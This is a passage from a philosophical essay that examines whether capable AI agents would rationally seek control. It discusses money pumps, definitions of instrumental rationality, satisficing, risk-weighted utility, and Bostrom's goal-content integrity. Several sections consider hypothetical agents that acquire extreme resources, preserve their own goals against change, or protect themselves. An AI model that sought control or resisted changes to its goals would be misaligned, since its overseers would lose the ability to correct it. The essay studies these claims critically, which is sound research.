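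Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. If she has refused to pay $1 for the egg, she won't pay $2 for it, and if she has refused the free album, she won't pay $1 for it. She ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing. If she knows this, she has no reason to pay for protection.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required this policy, but he denies that rationality requires it. In his view, the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. By the second offer, the woman can no longer pay only $1, so paying $2 would not be irrational. He therefore thinks she must guard against paying $2, even if she is certain she won't.

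That last step is hard to accept. Someone who knows that she always stops at two drinks can safely walk into a bar, whether or not a third drink would be irrational. To avoid the loss, the woman only has to follow the rule and expect to follow it. Gustafsson's argument may still show something about what rationality requires, if one accepts his view about past options. But it gives little reason to predict that capable agents will have complete preferences. Bales is less convinced by this objection. He suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness works when the aim is to model a machine's behaviour, though he doesn't develop one.

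### Independence and continuity

The rule can't block one money pump against agents who violate Independence. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way.

Suppose she holds a lottery ticket. It has a two-in-three chance of reaching a final round, in which a coin toss decides between $3 million and nothing, so it gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million. A trader offers to go away for $1. If she refuses and the ticket reaches the final round, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss, and she knows she will accept. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She would rather keep the ticket and be $1 poorer,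 so she pays. She could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

To avoid the loss, she would have to toss the coin at a moment when she preferred the million. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, sticking to a plan even when you would now rather do something else. Gustafsson thinks choosing against your own preference is irrational. If she instead changes her preferences to match the plan, she no longer has the preferences he was criticising.

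This pump works without completeness, so having some preferential gaps wouldn't protect her. But it supports only a weak form of independence, on which adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options must not reverse a strict preference. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a stronger form, on which the preference must not turn into indifference or a gap either. Gustafsson's argument for that form assumes completeness and transitivity, so if completeness has no good defence, the argument relies on an unsupported premise.

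Nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person would pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of death, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Gustafsson regards this as almost a money pump, because the payment stays the same while the benefit shrinks towards nothing.

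But the person does get something for the penny. As Bales points out, this is not a guaranteed loss, so it doesn't show that an agent must satisfy continuity to avoid one. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by the chance of death and considers candy and money only to break ties. She satisfies the other three axioms, but no ordinary utility function represents her preferences. Even so, every trade she accepts moves her up one fixed ranking, so no series of trades can bring her back to where she started with less money.

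Expected-utility maximisers also face a puzzle if the series of offers never ends. Suppose a trader keeps offering an agent more money. The agent can stop at any time, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay a fee. Accepting each new offer is better than stopping, but accepting them all is worse than never having started. Gustafsson argues that an agent that foresees this outcome would not accept them all. It may have to forgo a sure gain, but its preferences don't force it to pay for what it already had.

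### Whether capable agents would become immune

Gustafsson thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on its luck in avoiding traders. In his view, preferences are irrational if a money pump could exploit them, even if no agent ever meets one. The cosmic argument, however, is a prediction about what agents will do, so it matters how likely they are to meet a money pump and what it would take to become immune.

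Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods. Most real-life exploitation uses other methods, such as fraud, threats or better information, and an agent that satisfies all four axioms is as vulnerable to these as any other agent.

Making an agent immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. If the agent describes the world in fine detail, maximising exactly in every situation would also take more computation than is feasible. And if a machine with circular preferences builds a successor that simply prefers A to C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C, which its maker would regard as a waste.

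Whether correcting an agent's preferences is worthwhile depends on how often the pump would run. If the agent loses 3 on each trip round the circle and the correction costs 1,000, the correction is worthwhile only if someone would otherwise lead the agent round at least 334 times. An agent that notices the first few losses can instead stop trading with that person.

Bales also points to organisations that survive strong competition even though they can be exploited. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each has consistent preferences, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A trader could in principle pump the board for money, yet companies still use majority votes, presumably because this rarely happens or because voting has other advantages.

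*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on such losses for one kind of inconsistent belief, where a predictor's present forecast differs from the forecast it expects to make after learning more. If D is the distance between the two forecasts, and the predictor can't lose more than it has, the largest loss that a series of bets can guarantee is D/(1 + D) of its wealth. For example, if it puts the chance of rain at 60% but expects its later forecast to average 50%, D is 0.1 and the largest sure loss is about 9% of its wealth. With a difference of one percentage point, the largest sure loss is about 1%. The result doesn't cover preferences, but it suggests that correcting a small inconsistency may bring only a small benefit.

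Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. He accepts a weaker claim, that developers' efforts and the selection of capable systems will push machines towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers. He expects this push to be strongest in situations that machines often meet and where exploitation is a real danger. But, as Grace warned, nobody knows how strong the push is.

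Training could also produce maximisers without money pumps. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning, a common training method, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so gives the agent an explicit objective. Developers could go further and train for consistency itself. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using theorems about consistent choice both to evaluate models and to adjust their training. One of these theorems, by the economist Sydney Afriat, shows that some utility function fits a set of purchases made at different prices exactly when the purchases meet a certain condition, roughly that they never reveal a circle of preferences. Developers could penalise a model for violating this condition, even if no trader would ever exploit the violation. This is still only a proposal, so it shows how the pressure to maximise might become strong, not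 that it already is.

### What a successful argument would buy

Even if all these difficulties had answers, and every capable agent became immune to sure losses by satisfying the four axioms, it would follow only that each agent maximises the expectation of some utility function. That function need not favour control. Otto, who wanted only to do nothing, satisfied the axioms when he turned down a continent, and no trader could have led him into a sure loss.

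The argument does give an agent a reason not to waste what it has, for example by paying 3 to end up back where it started. But Omohundro's wider claim, that agents will also want to acquire more, needs a premise about their goals, as Bales argued, and the threat of exploitation doesn't provide one. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which implies that no such theory exists yet. Even the commenter who defended coherence theorems against Thornley agreed that the theorems can't show that machines would be dangerous without a separate argument that the machines will be goal-directed.

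Gustafsson's coffee drinker could escape the money pump by reversing any one of her three preferences. She would then rank one, two or three lumps of sugar first, and no trader could exploit her through a cycle of trades. None of these rankings would give her more reason than before to seek control over resources, for example by buying a sugar plantation.

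## Deciding whether the rationality premise is a definition or a claim

Money-pump arguments don't establish that every capable agent maximises expected utility, so premise 1 needs other support. The quickest solution is to define "instrumentally rational" as maximising expected utility. A rational agent that fails to maximise would then be impossible by definition, like a married bachelor. We would still need to find out whether any actual person or machine fits the definition.

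The alternative is to use the phrase in its ordinary sense. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012), we are instrumentally rational when we "take necessary and effective means to our ends". For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking is rational to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around smokers. On this reading, premise 1 is the claim that taking suitable means to one's ends always amounts to maximising expected utility, and a person can deny that without contradiction.

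The rationality premise can be a definition or a claim, as long as the argument keeps to one reading. Suppose a taxi firm defines a "good driver" as one who always minimises journey time. Good drivers in the firm's sense will break the speed limit whenever that saves time and has no drawback for them. It doesn't follow that a careful person whom everyone calls a good driver will do the same. The cosmic argument makes a similar mistake if it proves something about maximisers and then applies it to every agent that is good at getting what it wants.

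### How writers use the term

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes this skill from rationality in a fuller sense, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom prefers the narrower notion because he wants to predict what different systems would do. He also allows that a superintelligence might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

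Skill at planning comes in degrees and does not by itself imply maximisation. Skill alone does not explain why Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips, since a skilled planner satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success could have stopped.

Tarsney treats expected-utility maximisation both as a substantive assumption and as the definition of instrumental rationality, and notes that it is the standard assumption in research on machine learning and AI safety. The two are compatible, because the definition leaves open whether future machines will fit it. Tarsney mentions one possible reason to think they will, that optimisation will eliminate agents vulnerable to sure losses, but says he is sceptical of it. His theorems therefore describe what an agent will do if it maximises expected utility.

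Another approach puts some of the conclusion into the definition of intelligence. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, calls preserving autonomy and continuing to operate "universal prerequisites for intelligence". She lists autonomy and self-preservation, alongside learning, memory and problem-solving, among the behaviours that distinguish intelligent systems. If this list is a definition, every intelligent system protects itself, but only because we would not call a system intelligent if it didn't. A program that designed excellent bridges but let anyone switch it off would not count as intelligent.

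Morris also supports the list with observations of slime moulds, single cells, economies and other systems, which suggests that she means it as an empirical generalisation, so a counterexample could refute it. Even if it is true, protecting oneself is very different from seeking unlimited control. Morris expects that people could negotiate and cooperate with advanced machines.

### Three ways to the station

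Suppose Ines wants to catch a train. A bus would get her to the station on time with probability 0.95 and a taxi with probability 0.99. She could also seize all the roads in the city and clear them of traffic, which would raise the probability to 0.999. Catching the train is worth 1 to her and missing it 0. She also cares about her money and other people's journeys, so the table includes a deduction for the money each plan would use and the journeys it would disrupt.

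| Means | Chance of catching the train | Loss to her other goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.948 |
| Taxi | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Seizing the roads | 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.399 |

If instrumental rationality requires her only to take some sufficient means to catching the train, and a 95% chance is sufficient, she may choose any of the three options. If it requires her to maximise her chance of catching it, she must seize the roads. If it requires her to maximise over all her goals, she must take the taxi. In that case, she should seize the roads only if the loss to her other goals would be less than 0.029. If she minded the taxi fare enough to count it as a loss of over 0.042, she should take the bus.

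Premise 1 concerns the utility function that represents all of Ines's preferences, so the relevant numbers are the totals in the last column. If she cared only about trains, we could conclude that she will seize the roads because 0.999 is greater than 0.99, but she has other preferences too.

### Means–end coherence

Immanuel Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are necessary for it and in their power, so far as reason governs what they do. Philosophers now often state a similar requirement by saying that it is incoherent to intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, but not intend that means.

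Suppose the buses and taxis are on strike, seizing the roads is impossible, and Ines can reach the station only by bicycle. To be coherent, she must either intend to cycle or give up her intention to catch the train. On an ordinary day she has three ways to get there, so none of them is necessary. She would be incoherent if she intended to catch the train but ruled out all three, though she could choose any one of them and remain coherent.

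More control is rarely a necessary means to an end. A chess machine that intends to win tonight's game doesn't need a second computer if it can win with the one it has. But if it intends to win as many games as possible and would win more with a second computer, acquiring one is a necessary means to that end. Coherence can therefore require an agent to keep seeking control, but only if the agent's end already includes "as many as possible" and the agent keeps that end.

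Giving up an end may not always be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who cannot give up an end and cannot stop believing that he will achieve it only if he intends to kill his rival. He can be coherent only by intending to kill. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever is necessary for what he ought to do, it seems that he ought to intend the killing, which is very hard to believe. One way out is to deny that people always ought to be coherent. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Instrumental Rationality*, accordingly distinguishes what it is coherent to intend from what one has reason to intend. A machine with unalterable goals would be in the same position, though coherence would still require it to intend only the means it believed necessary.

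The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that a principle can guide people only if they can violate it. This is a problem for the definitional reading if that reading counts every possible agent as a maximiser. Otto, who wants only to do nothing, could get no guidance from a rule he would satisfy whatever he did.

Other philosophers, such as Tenenbaum in *Rational Powers in Action III*, hold that someone pursuing an end must pursue sufficient means to it, not just necessary ones. His example is baking a cake, which he calls a "gappy" action because not everything the baker does in that time is a means to the cake. For example, she can telephone a friend while it is in the oven. If she cared only about the cake and had to maximise the chance of it being perfect, she would have to stay and watch it.

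Even this principle is disputed. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* argues against Tenenbaum's claim that an agent who knowingly fails to pursue some sufficient means is irrational. It also points out that people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend but have not yet begun to do. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) starts from the idea that the value of actions gives us our reasons for doing them. On his view, someone with good reason to pursue an end has reason to follow any one of the plans that would help achieve it. None of these accounts requires Ines to choose the most reliable route.

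### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. One can read this as advice for a maximiser with limited time. If Ines knows that the bus is fairly reliable, and comparing every other route would take an hour, taking the bus may well have the highest expected utility once she takes that hour into account.

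A more radical view is that she may knowingly choose a worse option even if a better one would take no more effort. Suppose the taxi is free, equally pleasant and just as easy to find, and differs from the bus only in being more reliable. A maximiser would say that Ines has a reason to take the taxi and no reason to take the bus. A defender of satisficing can accept this and still deny that she is irrational to take the bus, because a 95% chance is enough for her. Many people find it odd to pass up a free improvement for no reason. But the cosmic argument works only if passing up such an improvement is always irrational, and not just odd.

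How much restraint satisficing allows depends on what counts as enough. If Ines considers only the train and wants at least a 90% chance of catching it, all three options are acceptable. If she wants at least 98%, the bus is no longer acceptable, and if she wants at least 99.5%, she has to seize the roads. If she instead wants a total of at least 0.9 over all her goals, the bus and the taxi are acceptable but seizing the roads is not.

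Satisficing also permits restraint but does not require it. An agent that wants only a 90% chance of catching the train might choose at random among the acceptable plans and seize the roads one time in three. It might even build a machine that maximises that chance, if that was the first adequate plan it thought of.

### Preferences and the desires behind them

Thoma questions whether an agent must always follow its preferences. Suppose the man who has given up smoking goes to a party and, for that evening, prefers a cigarette to none. If his current preferences determine what is rational for him, he should smoke. But his desires for health, pleasure and self-respect may not have changed, and this preference may not reflect them accurately. If what is rational depends on those more basic desires instead, he can rationally refuse the cigarette.

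Money pumps illustrate how, according to Thoma, decision theory confuses two standards for judging an agent's choices, its preferences and its more basic desires. Money pumps seem bad because the agent loses something it more basically desires, such as money. But the rule that an agent must always choose what it prefers is plausible only if its preferences are the standard. If its more basic desires are the standard, the agent can avoid the loss without permanently changing its preferences, by acting against a preference at a crucial moment or changing it temporarily.

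Basic desires may also fail to determine a single ranking. Suppose Ines wants to save money, arrive dry and get some exercise, but these desires don't settle whether the bus is better than cycling. She could prefer the bus on Monday and the bicycle on Tuesday, and both preferences might be acceptable ways of summing up the same desires.

In Thoma's view, only agents that want stable dispositions to choose lack this freedom, because temporary changes of preference and exceptions would frustrate that desire.

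One reply is that any agent with a large, long project has a practical reason to be stable, because an agent that builds a fleet one year and dismantles it the next will not settle many planets. This reason may apply to much of what the agent does. But it comes from the project, so it can't show that rationality requires the project. It also needn't apply to choices that don't affect the project, such as whether to take a bus or ride a bicycle.

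### Giving extra weight to risk

In Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, an agent should take effective means to its ends, but agents may differ in how they weigh the good and bad possibilities in a gamble. Suppose a gamble gives an agent a utility of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is p, but its value in Buchak's theory is r(p), where r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk.

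If r(p) = p², a 60% chance of utility 1, and otherwise 0, is worth 0.36, so the agent prefers a sure 0.5 even though the gamble's expected utility is 0.6. The agent may value the prize and judge its chances exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does, but it gives less weight to what happens only in the better cases.

When there are more than two outcomes, we arrange their utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. The agent is certain of getting at least u₁, and each improvement on it counts according to the probability of getting at least that much:

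u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

The formula can fit Allais's example, which no utility function fits under the orthodox theory. Suppose $2,400 has a utility of 1 and $2,500 a utility of 1.1, again with r(p) = p². In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.33² × 0.1, or about 0.991, which is less than the utility of 1 from a certain $2,400. In the second choice, a 34% chance of $2,400 is worth 0.34², or about 0.116, and a 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 0.33² × 1.1, or about 0.120. The agent therefore takes the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second, as many people do. These choices violate independence, so the money pump for such agents applies to this one.

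Buchak also found that agents who weigh risks this way may decline free information. The photographer example shows how. He has a 50% chance of fine weather and values good pictures at 1, a wasted trip at 0 and a day at home at 0.4. If he weights a probability p as p², travelling without a forecast is worth only 0.25, so he stays at home.

Suppose a free forecast is right 75% of the time. If it predicts fine weather, he will have a 75% chance of pictures, worth 0.5625, so he will travel. If it predicts rain, he will stay at home. Before he looks, he therefore faces a 37.5% chance of pictures, a 50% chance of a day at home and a 12.5% chance of a wasted trip. This is worth

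0.875² × 0.4 + 0.375² × 0.6, or about 0.391.

That is less than the 0.4 he gets by staying at home without looking at the forecast, so he should refuse it. An expected-utility maximiser would look, because the forecast would raise the value of his best plan from 0.5 to 0.575.

The photographer could safely look at the forecast if he could commit to staying at home whatever it was. The proof that more control does no harm still applies to an agent that can choose a whole plan and keep to it. But if he reconsiders after seeing the forecast, he will make a choice he now wants to avoid. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on premise 1. If rational agents may weigh risks in Buchak's way and choose again at each step, some of them can rationally refuse a free increase in their options.

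Risk-weighting can make an agent more interested in control. Squaring the chances of catching the train gives about 0.903 for the bus, 0.980 for the taxi and 0.998 for seizing the roads, so an agent that cared only about the train would still seize the roads. Raising the chance from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth about 0.018 to this agent, twice as much as to an expected-utility maximiser, so it would accept a greater loss elsewhere to do it. Risk-weighting makes long shots less attractive, however. An agent with u = r should give up nine safe units for a chance of 10²⁰ units if that chance is above 9 × 10⁻²⁰, but if it weighs probabilities by p², the chance must be above 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

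### Whether seeking control promotes a goal

Anyone who reads premise 1 as a claim about taking means to ends needs to explain what makes something a means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows.

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. For almost any goals that a superintelligent agent might have, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
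3. Therefore almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second. Pressing a magic button that immediately achieved one of an agent's goals would promote that goal on any plausible account, so every agent would have a reason to press it. Acting to acquire resources is less direct, because the attempt may fail, and even if it succeeds, the agent must still use the resources.

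On a *probabilistic* account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some alternative would, so we need to specify the alternative. Suppose Ines has only a 20% chance of seizing the roads, and if she fails, the police will hold her until the train has left. If she tries, her chance of catching the train is about 20%, which is higher than if she stays in bed but much lower than if she takes the taxi. If we compare trying to seize the roads with staying in bed, she has a reason to try, but a much stronger reason to take the taxi. If we compare it with her best alternative, she has no reason to try.

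On a *fit-based* account, roughly, an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes. It is even less clear that seizing the roads does this, because Ines could control every road in the city and still be at home.

Sharadin argues that both accounts of promotion undermine Bostrom's worrying conclusion, and that without a better account we have no reason to be frightened by arguments from instrumental convergence. This seems too strong if the agent is a maximiser, because a maximiser compares the expected utility of its options directly and doesn't need a concept of promotion. If acquiring extreme resources has the highest expected utility, it will acquire them. Sharadin's objection is more effective against someone who treats "this would promote my goal" as enough to show what a rational agent will do.

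Sharadin also points out that philosophers have used the same kind of argument to reach much friendlier conclusions. On a common interpretation, Kant argues that limited beings will sometimes need help whatever their goals, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls's theory of justice relies on "primary goods" that people would want whatever they think a good life is. Korsgaard argues that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to have goals, and tries to derive a commitment to morality from this.

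The difference comes partly from these writers' assumptions about agents' circumstances. Kant's argument concerns beings with physical and mental limits. An agent that could do everything for itself might not need anyone's help, but an agent with limits could have convergent reasons both to acquire resources and to be a good neighbour. The concept of a means doesn't determine which reasons are stronger.

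### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

A plan to expand across the galaxy needs a goal that lasts for a very long time. Bostrom argues that agents will tend to protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He calls this *goal-content integrity*.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence are concerned with means-rationality, so they can't say that an agent should keep a goal because it is a good one.

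One of Southan, Ward and Semler's examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. They conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and eating it was no longer her goal on Tuesday.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue that Ronya was not irrational on Monday, even though she made sure that her goal would not be achieved. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack a means to your goal, but they make an exception when that means is the goal itself, because the failure can then happen only when you no longer have the goal.

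A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* responds by adapting another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and pressing the button is a necessary means to achieving it. Means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not the failure to achieve the goal comes later.

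The critic seems right about Marian. If she threw away her paint on the first day, she would be irrational that day, even though she would not fail to finish the wall until the next. But the ban on incoherent attitudes also allows an agent to give up a goal immediately. If Marian drops her intention to paint the wall, she no longer needs the means. She cannot coherently go on intending to finish the wall while knowingly letting that intention lapse before she can finish it.

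An expected-utility maximiser has less freedom, at least if its present utility function assigns values to the future. Suppose Marian's utility is 1 if the wall is blue on the second day and 0 otherwise. If pressing the button gives her a 95% chance of finishing and not pressing it gives her none, she should press it. Participants in the discussion express the difference with two formulas. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and Vₜ the value that the agent's goals at that time give to it. An agent might maximise the expectation of either

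Σₜ V₀(sₜ) or Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ).

The left-hand formula scores every future state by the agent's present goals, so the agent has a reason to protect those goals. The right-hand formula scores each state by the goals the agent has at the time, so an agent that maximised it would want to replace its goals with very easy ones, such as wanting the wall to stay as it is.

Southan replies that the argument does not depend on any utility function and does not predict that agents will change their goals. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and can be instrumentally rational. He denies only that abandoning it is instrumentally irrational. The timing problem therefore challenges the claim that taking means to ends *requires* an agent to preserve its goals. It has little force against an agent that maximises by its present standards.

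Even those agents may choose to change their goals when the change serves their present ones. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trade with it. An agent might also want to become more compassionate, or discard a rarely relevant part of its utility function because storing it takes too much space.

Agents may also keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. One participant in the discussion expects people to build machines that protect their own values, because humans protect theirs and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but it is a prediction about what people will build, and it covers fewer agents than a principle about all rational agents.

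### What rationality requires and what agents do

Showing that rationality permits an agent to stop seeking control does not show that the agent will stop. If Ines cares only about catching the train, the requirement to take some sufficient means allows her to take the bus, but it also allows her to seize the roads. And even if rationality required her to seize them, she might still take the bus out of habit, as many people keep buying cigarettes after deciding to quit smoking.

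Some writers try to predict behaviour without a theory of rationality or any assumption about an agent's psychology. They argue that the danger comes from the plans available to the agent. Suppose a task is extremely difficult, such as quickly inventing a way to run a copy of a human brain on a computer. If most plans that would succeed involve taking dangerous amounts of control, then a system that succeeds will probably be dangerous, whatever its motives.

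But plans have no effect until an agent chooses one. The roads and timetables determine Ines's chances of catching the train, which are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. Which option she takes depends on her psychology, including her goals, her rules of thumb, the plans that occur to her and the order in which she considers them. If she refuses to harm other people, her best chance is 0.99, which is 0.009 lower than if she were willing to. The size of this reduction depends on her circumstances. If there were no buses or taxis, and she had no other harmless way to get there, refusing would lower her chance from 0.999 to zero.

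Instrumental convergence, which is about most *goals*, is also easy to confuse with this claim that most *plans* for a single difficult goal are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 plans would get Ines to the station on time, and 990 of them involve seizing the roads. If she picks one of the 1,000 at random, she has a 99% chance of seizing the roads. If she tries the simplest plans first, or discards any that harm other people, we can infer very little about what she will do from the figure of 990.

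Counting plans can still be informative. If someone slides a door shut between two equal containers of gas, they will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door very quickly could do it. If safe plans are as rare as those uneven arrangements, and an agent's way of choosing does not favour them, the count will predict its behaviour well. But if ten plans in a thousand are safe, an agent that is looking for a safe plan can find one much more easily.

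The theorem of Turner and colleagues also makes an assumption about how agents choose, which is that they always follow an optimal policy. Similar results can hold for agents that satisfice, but those results also need an assumption about how an agent gets from its goals to its plans. An observer who knew the timetables and every theory of rationality could not work out how Ines would travel. Watching her take the bus on forty mornings would help more, though it would not show what she would do if the buses stopped.
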